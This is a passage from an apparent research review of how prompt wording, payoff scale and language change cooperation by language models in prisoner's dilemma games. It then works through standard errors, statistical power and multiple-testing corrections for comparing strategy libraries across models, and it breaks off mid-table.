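Whether such an effect counts against a model depends on what the new wording changed. A prompt may change the task by giving the model another goal, raising the stakes or describing the other player as a friend. People respond to such changes too, and a model that cooperates with friends and competes with rivals may be behaving sensibly. Changes that leave the task the same, such as writing the instructions as a list instead of a paragraph, should make no difference. If a model cooperates when given the paragraph but defects when given the list, the general claim that it cooperates is false.

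### The game against the social setting

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) is an early test of changes that alter the task. Lorè and Heydari gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which cooperating is always best. They set each game in five situations, such as a summit between heads of state, a meeting between two CEOs and a chat between friends. Each model made 300 separate choices for each of the 20 combinations of game and situation.

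They then measured how much each game and each setting helped predict the choice. On average, the settings mattered about three times as much as the games for GPT-3.5. This ratio was roughly reversed for GPT-4, and the two mattered almost equally for LLaMa-2. GPT-3.5 tended to defect even in the game where cooperating is always best, so it probably didn't understand the rules.

GPT-4 cooperated in two of the games and defected in the other two in almost every setting, but between friends it cooperated in all four. Its explanations mentioned the value of a long-term relationship, although the game descriptions ruled this out. It was in effect playing a game with consequences beyond the stated payoffs. Lorè and Heydari cite an experiment in which people also played the same game differently depending on whether it was presented as a Wall Street venture or a community endeavour.

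### One persona in three layouts

Ye and colleagues tested changes meant to be superficial. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, 30 times per condition. Both copies had the same persona, a strategic participant who maximises long-term payoff. It was written as a prose paragraph, a bulleted list or a two-column table.

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of moves when its persona was written as prose, 23.0% when it was written as a list and 97.0% when it was written as a table. The next table shows the changes in cooperation, in percentage points, for all four models.

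| Change | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, prose to list | −75.2 | −35.7 | −77.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona, prose to table | −1.2 | −36.0 | −14.3 | −7.7 |
| Game, standard to moral wording | +19.3 | −9.0 | +0.8 | +2.2 |
| Game, standard to risk wording | +4.7 | −7.5 | +3.3 | −6.7 |
| Record of past moves, largest difference between four formats | 6.2 | 13.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

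GPT-5.2's fall of 75.2 points has a 95% confidence interval of 62 to 88, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Gemini's 13.8-point difference in the last row is not statistically significant. Thirty runs were too few to show whether Gemini is sensitive to the format of the record.

Ye and colleagues treat a change in the game's wording as meaningful and a change in the persona's layout as meaningless. The moral wording presented a choice between cooperating "fairly" and exploiting the other person. The risk wording described cooperation as "safer but vulnerable" and defection as "riskier". This is wrong, because a defector always earns at least 1 point and a cooperator can earn 0. A model that responds to the risk wording may just be acting on this false description.

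The moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, so cooperation under the standard wording was at most 80.7%. In the persona experiment, the same prose persona produced 98.2% cooperation. The published prompts for the two experiments describe the same game, but one tells the model to maximise its total points and the other asks for "a reasonable action". If this difference in ordinary wording caused the gap, it affected cooperation almost as much as the moral language did.

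### Do the three personas mean the same?

The list version of the persona differs from the prose version in more than layout. The prose tells the model to seek an advantage "while staying competitive", a qualification at the end of a sentence. The list makes this a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive", with the same rank as maximising payoff. A reader could reasonably take the list as a request to beat the other player, and in this game a player can only outscore an opponent by defecting.

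The table uses almost the same phrases as the list. If those phrases caused the drop in cooperation, both versions should lower it by about the same amount, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated far more with the table than with the list. One possible reason is that the table labels maximising payoff as the "Goal" and being competitive as the "Style", which restores the order of importance lost when the prose was turned into a list.

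So part of the 75-point fall may be a response to differences in meaning rather than layout. GPT-5.2's cooperation would still be unreliable, because those differences are so slight that the researchers regarded the versions as equivalent. A test of layout alone would need exactly the same sentences in all three formats.

### How two players enlarge a small change

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four fixed opponents: Tit-for-Tat, a random player, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. For each opponent $o$, they measured the change $\Delta_o$ in the model's cooperation rate when its persona changed. They averaged the sizes of these four changes and subtracted the result from the size of the change between two copies of the model:

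$$A = |\Delta_{\text{copies}}| - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{o}|\Delta_o|.$$

A positive $A$, which Ye and colleagues call amplification, means the change has a larger effect between two copies. For the change from prose to list, $A$ is $0.752 - 0.271 = 0.481$ for GPT-5.2, 0.462 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.287 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A player cooperates in the first round. After that, it cooperates with a probability of 99% if its partner has just cooperated and 10% if its partner has just defected. A new prompt lowers the 99% to 90% and changes nothing else. Over ten rounds, its average cooperation rates are:

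| Opponent | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 99.1% | 91.0% |
| Random | 59.1% | 55.0% |
| Always defects | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Tit-for-Tat | 97.8% | 80.3% |
| A copy with the same prompt | 96.6% | 72.3% |

When the prompt changes, cooperation falls by 24 points between two copies but by an average of only 7 against the fixed opponents. Between copies, an extra defection usually makes the partner defect, which usually makes the first player defect again. The partner's prompt has also changed, so it starts some of these runs of defection itself. Against the player that always cooperates, an extra defection has no further consequences.

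The payoffs confirm that GPT-5.2's copies ended up in mutual defection. Two players average 3 points each when both cooperate, 2.5 when one defects and 1 when both defect. Changing from prose to a list lowered the average payoff by 1.48 points and cooperation by 75.2 percentage points. These two drops imply that the share of rounds with mutual cooperation fell by about 78 percentage points, while mutual defection rose by about 73 and one-sided defection by about 5.

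DeepSeek V3.2 showed the reverse. The same change of persona shifted its cooperation by an average of 10 points against the fixed opponents but only 1.3 points between two copies, so $A$ was about −0.09. By the same calculation, about 3% of rounds went from mutual cooperation to one-sided defection, and mutual defection didn't rise, so the occasional extra defection didn't lead to repeated retaliation. If two copies of DeepSeek cooperate most of the time, they may also rarely reach the situations in which the persona matters, whereas a random or hostile opponent forces the model into them.

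### The description of the opponent

The two kinds of match differ in their prompts as well as in whether both players react to each other. The prompt described a fixed opponent as one that "follows a fixed external policy" and a copy as another model "with the same prompt framing". Given these descriptions, a model might sensibly look for weaknesses in the fixed opponent and cooperate with the copy.

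GPT-5.2's results with the table persona suggest that these descriptions mattered. Switching from prose to table changed cooperation between two copies by only 0.012, but the average change against fixed opponents was 0.589. Two copies cooperated almost all the time with either persona. Tit-for-Tat and the player that always cooperates would also have cooperated throughout with anyone who did the same. If GPT-5.2 had played against these two as it did against its copy, the average change over all four opponents could barely have exceeded 0.5, even if it had completely reversed its behaviour towards the other two. It must therefore have treated at least one of these two cooperative opponents differently from its copy.

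Ye and colleagues calculated $A$ for twelve changes in each of the four models and found amplification in only 9 of the 48 cases, the opposite in 15, and no detectable difference in 24. Ten of the 15 came from Claude Haiku 4.5. A test against simple programs is thus a poor guide to how much a prompt will matter between two models, since it could underestimate or overestimate the effect.

### Multiplying the payoffs

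*More at Stake* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) also had copies of a model play each other. The original version, from January 2026, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, and the latest version tested five newer models. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the payoffs were penalties representing years in prison, which each player had to keep low. Each player's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish.

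The researchers multiplied all penalties by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000 in the latest version. For a player who only wants the lowest total penalty, the best reply to any strategy stays the same. But in the story, the penalty for mutual cooperation rises from a week in prison to 2,000 years, and a person might well take that into account.

The January version used a neural network to classify each model's record of play as one of four simple rules: always cooperate, always defect, Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay Lose-Shift. The network was trained on simulated games between these rules and a random player. It classified nearly half the records as Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay Lose-Shift, and the share it classified as always defect roughly halved as the penalties grew a hundredfold.

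The latest version first checks which rules fit a record exactly. Several often do, because three of the four rules predict unbroken cooperation with a cooperative partner, and the network then chooses among them. If no rule fits, the network alone assigns the label. About 95% of Tit-for-Tat labels and 97% of Win-Stay Lose-Shift labels come from records that fit no rule. These labels show which rule a model's play most resembles, but they are poor evidence that the model was following it.

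Cooperation rates don't depend on the labels. In the latest version, they are:

| Model | × 0.01 | × 1 | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 45% | 44% | 41% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 58% | 63% | 66% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 77% | 75% | 73% | 68% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 42% | 42% | 40% | 41% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 81% | 88% | 65% | 87% |

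Higher stakes raised cooperation in GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 and lowered it in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3. Without Grok, the average effect across models is not statistically significant. Even Grok's pattern is hard to explain as a response to stakes, because its cooperation drops by 22 points when the multiplier goes from 10 to 100 and recovers at 1,000. The printed numbers seem to affect cooperation in ways unrelated to the severity of the penalties.

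The size of the penalties also changed the effect of the persona. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty is above 1, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated 34 and 58 points less when told "You are cooperative" than when told "You are selfish". At every larger scale, it cooperated 12 to 31 points more with the cooperative persona. The effect reversed in the same way for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Qwen3 did the opposite of what its persona called for at every scale, cooperating in 7% of moves when told it was cooperative and 80% when told it was selfish. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the prison story leaves it unclear whether "cooperative" means helping one's partner or helping the police. Qwen3's overall rate of about 43% therefore averages two opposite results and is a poor measure of its disposition to cooperate.

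### Language compared with the choice of model

The January version reported that the language of the prompt sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model, or more. In the latest version, the model accounts for 45% of the variation in cooperation across models, languages and scales, and language for only 1.5%. Particular combinations of model and language account for another 17%. No language makes models cooperative in general, but a change of language can affect a particular model a great deal. These are the cooperation rates with the original, unmultiplied penalties:

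| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 37% | 26% | 69% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 86% | 55% | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 78% | 81% | 70% | 83% |
| Qwen3 235B | 42% | 37% | 45% | 43% | 40% |
| Grok 4.20 | 88% | 80% | 99% | 54% | 84% |

In English, the five models differ by up to 46 points. Changing the language shifts Grok 4.20 by up to 45 points, Claude Haiku 4.5 by up to 43 and GPT-5.4 Nano by up to 39, so for these three, language can matter nearly as much as the choice of model. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 shift by only 13 and 8 points.

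However, the Chinese and Arabic prompts are flawed because they list the payoffs as penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward, which changes the task. If we leave them out, changing the language shifts GPT-5.4 Nano's result by 36 points, Grok 4.20's by 19, Claude Haiku 4.5's by 18 and the other two models' by less than 10.

An earlier version of the study found that the models used unconditional strategies more often in Chinese and Arabic, and attributed this to cultural associations in the training data. That version used the same testing framework, so the faulty sentence may have caused the difference instead.

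### What "this model cooperates" would have to mean

GPT-5.2 almost always cooperated with the prose persona and usually defected with the list, so testing only one of these formats would have been misleading. The evidence supports only the claim that two copies of GPT-5.2, each told that it faces a similar model, cooperate in nearly every round of a ten-round game when their persona is written in the specific prose or table tested. Ye and colleagues classify the broader claim of stable cooperation as "implementation-sensitive". They would call a claim robust only if it survived every change tested, by a standard the researchers set before seeing the results.

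Grok 4.20 is the least cooperative of the five models at the smallest payoff scale and the most cooperative at the original scale. A ranking based on one prompt may therefore reverse under another, even when the differences between models are far larger than sampling error.

A fair set of prompts would first check that the model understands the rules, using a game in which cooperating is always best, like the harmony game that de Melo and colleagues used. It would then describe the prisoner's dilemma in several ways, preferably written by different people, and repeat some descriptions word for word in different layouts. The names of the actions should vary too, since Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that renaming them could halve cooperation. If the set includes several kinds of opponent, the prompt should describe them all in the same way, unless the researchers want to test the description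 itself.

When a prompt change shouldn't matter, the lowest and highest cooperation rates are at least as informative as the average. When a change alters the goal, the stakes or the relationship between the players, researchers should report results separately for each version, because an average over friends and rivals doesn't show how the model treats either. They should also count unreadable answers separately. Ye et al. and Huynh et al. both record a defection when the model repeatedly fails to give a readable answer, so a prompt that only confuses the model about the answer format would make it look less cooperative.

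Testing many prompts can be cheap. Huynh and colleagues ran 12,000 games with six small or mid-priced models, in five languages and at ten payoff scales, for less than $160.

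## Can two studies show that one model is more sensitive to noise?

Under 10% noise, the Cooperative equilibrium share falls by an average of 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These averages fit Zúñiga Bolívar's prediction that newer models, Claude in particular, would cope better with noise. But the Claude 3.5 Sonnet figure comes from a separate study with only 100 runs per condition, so Zúñiga Bolívar's May 2026 paper calls the 7-point gap suggestive and does not claim that it confirms the prediction.

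### Four sampling errors in one comparison

Score a run 1 if it ends all-Cooperative and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be the true probability of a 1. The variance of one score is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

An equilibrium share is the average of $n$ such scores. Its variance is $p(1-p)/n$. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same formula for test questions marked right or wrong.

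Noise sensitivity is already a difference between two shares, so the gap between two models is a difference of differences:

$$(C_{\text{old, clean}} - C_{\text{old, noise}}) - (C_{\text{new, clean}} - C_{\text{new, noise}}).$$

Each of the four shares has its own sampling error. The errors are independent, so their variances add up, even where the formula subtracts a share. These are the four shares under the Default prompt:

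| Condition | Cooperative share | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no noise | 49% | 500 | 2.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, noise | 40% | 500 | 2.2 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no noise | 49% | 100 | 5.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, noise | 37% | 100 | 4.8 points |

The squares of the standard errors add up to about 58, so the standard error of the gap is 7.6 points.

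For shares between a third and a half, $p(1-p)$ is always close to its maximum of 1/4. Using 1/4 for all four shares gives a figure that works for any of the prompts:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{500}+\frac{0.25}{500}+\frac{0.25}{100}+\frac{0.25}{100}} \approx 0.077.$$

Zúñiga Bolívar reports a standard error of about 7.8 points. The newer model's observed sensitivity was 7 points lower, a gap 0.9 standard errors from zero. If the two models were equally sensitive, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 37% of the time. The 95% confidence interval ranges from the newer model being 8 points more sensitive to 22 points less sensitive.

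The older study contributes five sixths of the variance. Willis and colleagues published no standard errors, but these can be calculated from just the shares and the number of runs. The May paper describes the number of runs as "likely" 100, although Willis and colleagues state it explicitly.

This problem is common in work on language models. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing model evaluations, notes that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

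### One prompt or three

The standard error of 7.8 points is for a single prompt style, but the 7-point gap is an average over three. Zúñiga Bolívar chose the larger error to be conservative. That is too cautious if the question is only about Default, Refine and Prose, because each style had its own simulations and the errors partly cancel. Averaging three independent gaps divides the standard error by $\sqrt{3}$, to 4.5 points. The z-score rises to 1.6 and the p-value falls to 0.12, still above the usual 0.05 threshold.

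But the gap varies widely across the three styles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 3 points more than its successor under Default, 18 more under Refine and 3 less under Prose. Nearly all of the average gap comes from Refine. Zúñiga Bolívar warns against relying on one averaged test because the results are so uneven.

A claim about how the two models respond to prompts in general would need a standard error calculated across prompts. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn against counting repeated observations of one subject as separate subjects. Here the prompts are the subjects, so there are three observations, however many times each prompt was run. The gaps of 3, 18 and −3 points have a standard deviation of 10.8, and their average has a standard error of 6.2, which gives a p-value of about 0.44.

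Miller also treats test questions as a sample from a larger pool. When questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text, he recommends calculating the standard error from the groups. In one reading test, this tripled the standard error.

### How many runs would be enough

The power of an experiment is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that 80% power requires the true effect to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and if the true effect is 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, the estimate has an 80% chance of reaching it.

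If both studies used $n$ runs per condition, the standard error of the gap would be $\sqrt{4 \times 0.25/n}$, or $1/\sqrt{n}$. Detecting a true gap of 7 points with 80% power then requires

$$0.07 = \frac{2.8}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n = 40^2 = 1{,}600.$$

Averaging over the three prompt styles reduces this to about 530 runs per condition. Both studies would need that many.

With the numbers of runs used, a true gap of 7 points had only a 15% chance of reaching significance under one prompt. Averaging over three prompts raised that chance to 35%. With one prompt, a gap had to be about 22 points to be detected reliably. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet really loses 13 points to noise, its successor would have to gain 9 points from noise to produce a gap that large.

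Low power also distorts significant results. With a standard error of 7.7 points, an observed gap must exceed 15 points to be significant. If the true gap were 7 points, every significant estimate in the right direction would be more than double the true gap.

Statisticians call a difference of differences an interaction. In a balanced experiment, an interaction has twice the standard error of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, its z-score is a quarter as large. Raising it to the same z-score takes $4^2$ times as much data, which is the "16 times" in the title.

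The two Claude models are a milder case because the interaction, a 7-point gap between their losses under noise, is relatively large. Their average loss is 9.5 points, with a standard error of 3.9 for one prompt style, so the existing runs show that noise hurts the pair on average. Measuring the gap with the same relative precision would take about seven times as many runs.

### Why new runs alone can't close the gap

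Running the newer model's simulations many more times takes little compute once the strategies exist, but it reduces only the newer model's contribution to the error. The older study's two conditions would still contribute an error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.25/100}$, or 7.1 points.

| Runs per condition for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Error, one prompt | z for a 7-point gap | Error, three prompts averaged | z for a 7-point gap |
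|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.7 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 1.57 |
| 2,000 | 7.2 | 0.97 | 4.2 | 1.67 |
| 10,000 | 7.1 | 0.98 | 4.1 | 1.71 |
| Unlimited | 7.1 | 0.99 | 4.1 | 1.71 |

Even with unlimited runs, the z-score stays below the required 1.96.

Rerunning the older model would help far more. With 500 runs per condition for both models, the standard error averaged over three prompts would be 2.6 points. A 7-point gap would then have a z-score of 2.7, and the experiment would have 77% power to detect it. Willis and colleagues published their strategies, so nobody would have to query Claude 3.5 Sonnet again.

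Zúñiga Bolívar considered this rerun but decided against it, arguing that adding one experiment to settle one hypothesis would make the analysis depend on the results. The concern is reasonable if a researcher keeps adding experiments until one gives the result they want. A researcher could avoid that by fixing the number of runs in advance, committing to publish the outcome either way, and leaving the original 100 runs out of the new estimate, since those runs prompted the question. The rerun would still compare only one strategy library per condition for each model.

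Pairing can also reduce the error without extra data. When two models answer the same test questions, Miller compares them question by question, which removes the variation they share. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. Moran runs from two separate studies can't be paired this way.

### Significant for one model and not for the other

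Under the Default prompt, the results give no evidence that the two models differ in their sensitivity to noise. With noise, Claude Sonnet 4.6 loses 9 points (standard error 3.1, p = 0.004) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet loses 12 (standard error 6.9, p = 0.08). The difference between these losses is 3 points, with a standard error of 7.6. Someone who tested each model separately could conclude that noise harms only the newer one, because only its loss is statistically significant, even though the older one lost more.

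*The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) makes this point in general, and it holds even when the two p-values are far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives the example of two identical experiments with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would ignore the first and treat the second as strong evidence, yet the two estimates differ by only 1.1 standard errors.

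The mistake is common. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect differed between males and females. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested each sex separately and treated the differing p-values as a sex difference. A direct comparison of the effects supported the title in only 48 papers and contradicted it in another 18.

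### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

Concluding that the two Claude models are equally sensitive to noise would be just as wrong. The confidence interval for one prompt includes zero, but also a 20-point improvement, which would matter a great deal. *Do undergraduate psychology statistics textbooks make connections to their underlying epistemological basis?* cites a survey in which more than half of the sampled articles contained the error of treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

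A non-significant result is informative only if its confidence interval is narrow. All three comparisons below are non-significant. The first two intervals are calculated from the published Aggressive shares and z-scores for balanced populations under Default, without noise.

| Comparison | Estimated difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, Aggressive share | 0.4 points | −1.3 to 2.2 |
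| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.1, Aggressive share | 1 point | −2.5 to 4.5 |
| The two Claude models, noise sensitivity under one prompt | 7 points | −8 to 22 |

The first comparison comes close to showing that two libraries are equal, because any real difference is probably under about 2 points. The third provides very little evidence either way. Zúñiga Bolívar likewise notes in the August paper that a non-significant difference between two laboratories is not "proven equality".

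An equivalence test can support a claim that two models are alike. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that is too small to matter, say 5 points, and then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and 5. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such tests, with the limits fixed in advance. If the two Claude models were exactly equal in noise sensitivity, a researcher would need about 3,400 runs per condition in both studies to have an 80% chance of showing it to within 5 points under one prompt. Showing that two models are alike can take more data than showing that they differ.

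### The other measure points the other way

The newer Claude looks more sensitive to noise when measured by the rise in its Aggressive share, which averages 17 points under noise, compared with 12 for the older model. This rise tracks lost cooperation better than noise sensitivity does.

The figures for the Aggressive share below and all the z-scores are calculated from the published tables. A positive z-score means the newer model is less sensitive to noise.

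| Prompt style | Cooperative share lost, newer / older | z | Aggressive share gained, newer / older | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 9 / 12 | 0.4 | 22 / 11 | −2.4 |
| Refine | −1 / 17 | 2.4 | 6 / 21 | 2.3 |
| Prose | 12 / 9 | −0.4 | 23 / 3 | −3.6 |
| Average | 6 / 13 | 1.6 | 17 / 12 | −1.6 |

The two averages have z-scores of equal size and opposite sign, and neither is significant. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could present the same simulations as a hint of either progress or decline.

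The measures disagree because of the Neutral share. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, noise hardly changes how often Neutral wins, so nearly all the Aggressive gains come from Cooperative. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the Cooperative share falls by only 6 points, while the Neutral share falls by 11, which noise sensitivity leaves out.

The average Aggressive share also hides large differences between prompts. The newer model looks clearly worse under Default and Prose, and better under Refine. But the Prose result depends on a strange number in the older study, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Aggressive share rises only from 14% to 17% with noise. The takeover formula, applied to the published payoffs, predicts 15% without noise and 31% with it, because noise leaves the three attitudes with almost the same payoffs. If the true rate were 31%, only about one in 900 samples of 100 runs would show 17 or fewer takeovers.

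The 17% may be a fluke or a misprint. Replacing it with 31% would raise the older model's average gain from 12 points to 16 and nearly eliminate the gap between the two models.

### Correcting for several tests

Several z-scores in the table exceed 1.96, but the table contains six comparisons of the two models, not counting the averages. At that threshold, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. With six independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26%.

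The Holm-Bonferroni correction keeps that chance at 5% or below, even if the tests are related, as these are. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With six tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05/6, the next below 0.05/5, and so on up to 0.05 for the last. The first result that misses its threshold counts as not significant, and so do all the later ones.

| Comparison | p-value | Threshold | Result |
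|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive share, Prose | 0.0003 | 0.0083 | significant |
| Aggressive share, Default | 0.015 | 0.010 | not significant, stop |
| Cooperative share, Refine | 0.017 | 0.0125 | not significant |
| Aggressive share, Refine | 0.024 | 0.017 | not significant |
| Cooperative share, Default | 0.69 | 0.025 | not significant |
| Cooperative share, Prose | 0.69 | 0.05 | not significant |

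Only the Prose result survives, and it is the one that depends on the strange 17%.

The outcome also depends on which tests are corrected together. Someone who had planned to look only at the Aggressive share would have three tests, with thresholds of 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, and all three would pass. Researchers should therefore settle the list of tests before they see the data.

The Refine result for the Cooperative share shows how easily a single prompt could mislead. Alone, it is an 18-point improvement (p = 0.017), while the gap under Default is only 3 points and not significant. But the two gaps differ by 15 points with a standard error of 10.7, which is too uncertain to support even the claim that the newer Claude improved more under Refine than under Default.

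### Differences that are large enough to see

Other comparisons in these studies have much stronger statistical evidence. For example, in balanced populations without noise under Default, the Aggressive share was 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for each of the other three Western models. The z-scores for these differences are about 7.

The 12-point difference is easier to detect than the 7-point gap between the Claude models, partly because it is larger. It also compares two shares instead of four, and each comes from 500 runs. Shares close to zero vary less from sample to sample, so with 500 runs the standard error is 0.6 points for a share of 2%, compared with 2.2 points for a share of 50%. Detecting a difference between 14% and 2% with 80% power would take about 76 runs per condition, so even the older study's 100 would have been enough.

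The Holm-Bonferroni correction does not change which differences are significant. Of the six pairs of Western models, the three that include Gemini 3.1 Pro pass easily. The pair with the next-smallest p-value has a p-value of 0.37 against a threshold of 0.017, so the procedure stops there. The four significant differences among the Chinese models have z-scores from 4.5 to 5.9 and also pass easily.

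## Why more simulation runs do not settle the matter

The z-scores of about 7 show that Gemini 3.1 Pro's Default library produces more aggressive takeovers than the other three Western libraries. But all 500 runs drew on the same programs, so they don't show that another 75 strategies from Gemini 3.1 Pro would do the same. The runs measure that library precisely, but it is only one sample of what the model might write. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges in the May 2026 study that its conclusions hold only for the libraries tested and that no alternatives were generated.

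### Variation between libraries and between runs

Two libraries from the same model can differ by chance. In the first version of their 2026 study of group games, Willis and colleagues found that some of GPT-5 Mini's strategies assumed a rota, such as even-numbered players cooperating in even-numbered rounds, and typically punished players who broke it. Players couldn't tell each other about the rota. This was partly why groups of 16 or more did very badly in the collective-risk game.

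Suppose one in ten of a model's strategies has a quirk like this. A random set of 25 strategies would include none with the quirk 7% of the time, and five or more 10% of the time. A set with none would look much better than a set with five or more, and rerunning the simulations with the same sets would only reproduce the difference.

Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation, across all the libraries a model might write, of the equilibrium share each would show after unlimited runs. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single run, which is at most 0.25. With $L$ libraries and $n$ runs of each, the average share has variance

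$$\frac{\tau^2}{L} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Ln}.$$

More runs shrink only the second term. The table uses an invented $\tau$ of 5 percentage points and gives both terms in squared percentage points.

| Libraries | Runs of each | Between-library part | Between-run part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 7.1 points |
| 1 | 500 | 25 | 5 | 5.5 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 25 | 0.25 | 5.0 points |
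| 5 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 5 | 2.5 points |

Three of the rows each use 500 runs in total, but spreading those runs over 20 libraries instead of one cuts the standard error by more than half. With one library, the usual formula would give a standard error of 2.2 points for 500 runs, but the real uncertainty about the model is 5.5 points.

The problem is worse for the gap in noise sensitivity between two models. Each 2026 model wrote one library for games without noise and another for games with it, so the gap can depend on four libraries per prompt. If $\tau$ were 5 points and the libraries were independent, even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of 10 points for one prompt, or 5.8 points for an average over three. The 7-point gap between the two Claude models is an average over three prompts, so it would be only 1.2 standard errors from zero.

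A larger library also helps, because it contains more independently written strategies. Willis and colleagues collected 512 strategies per attitude for the group games, about 20 times as many as in the two-player studies. If the strategies are independent, this makes $\tau$ about 4.5 times smaller. But one large library gives only one result, so researchers would need several smaller ones to measure directly how much results vary between libraries.

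### A library that was written twice

Nobody has measured $\tau$ for these models. The closest thing to a measurement comes from the correction to the May study, which replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro's incomplete Prose and Refine libraries (21 and 7 strategies) with full ones. Both versions of the study used 500 runs and started with four players of each attitude.

| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Incomplete library | Full library |
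|---|---|---|
| Refine, final shares (Aggressive / Cooperative / Neutral) | 18 / 40 / 42 | 27 / 40 / 33 |
| Refine, noise sensitivity | 10 | 3 |
| Prose, noise sensitivity | 10 | 14 |

The original 500 runs gave a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The Aggressive share under Refine rose by 9 points, or 3.4 standard errors if we count only the variation between runs.

Results from seven strategies vary far more than results from 75, so the 9-point shift overstates the variation between full libraries. If the variance of a library's result is inversely proportional to its size, the shift suggests a $\tau$ of 2 or 3 points for full libraries. That is a rough guess from one case, but a $\tau$ of 2.5 points would leave a 5-point standard error on the gap between two models under one prompt.

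A better estimate would take very little work, because the strategies are public. For each attitude, a researcher could draw 25 strategies at random from the existing 25, allowing repeats, then recalculate the equilibrium share, and repeat this a thousand times. The spread of the results would estimate $\tau$. This estimate would miss anything that affected a whole library at once, such as a change in the model version the company was serving that week.

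Another Default library from Qwen3-Max would probably behave much like the first in games without noise. Zúñiga Bolívar sorted the strategies in the August study into ten bins by how often they cooperated without noise. Within each attitude, all 25 of Qwen3-Max's Default strategies fell into the same bin, while GLM-5.1's Refine strategies were about as varied as if they had filled five bins equally. With noise, the two Qwen3-Max libraries might differ more, because strategies that always cooperate with each other in games without noise can respond very differently to a slip.

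### The converter as a second hidden source

A strategy written in words is often ambiguous, so the converter has to choose an interpretation. Suppose a Cooperative strategy is to retaliate against "repeated" defection. One converter might implement this as two defections in a row and another as three. Without noise, the choice never matters in games between cooperators. With 10% noise, a partner who always means to cooperate will defect twice in a row about nine times in 1,000 rounds, but three times in a row about once.

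Some of the 7-point gap between the two Claude models could come from how their strategies were converted. In 2025, Willis and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o convert Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strategies, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 converted its own. More runs would reproduce the whole gap, including any part due to the conversion.

When a model turns its own strategy descriptions into code, its coding ability can also affect which strategies reach the simulation. In the first version of the group-games study, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B couldn't code some of their descriptions. Willis and colleagues asked these models for 600 descriptions and kept only those that produced working programs, which they say probably favoured simpler strategies.

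The August study avoids this problem by using a single converter, but that converter, GPT-5.4 Mini, might still handle strategies written in one model's style more accurately than those written in another's. To check whether the choice of converter mattered, Zúñiga Bolívar had DeepSeek V4 reconvert 8 of the 75 strategies in each library and reran the balanced games without noise.

The Aggressive shares moved by at most 4 points, and the four significant differences between laboratories remained. But the attitude that won the most runs changed in five of the twelve combinations.

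| Combination | GPT-5.4 Mini converts all 75 | DeepSeek V4 converts 8 of them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Default | 9 / 47 / 44 | 13 / 41 / 46 |
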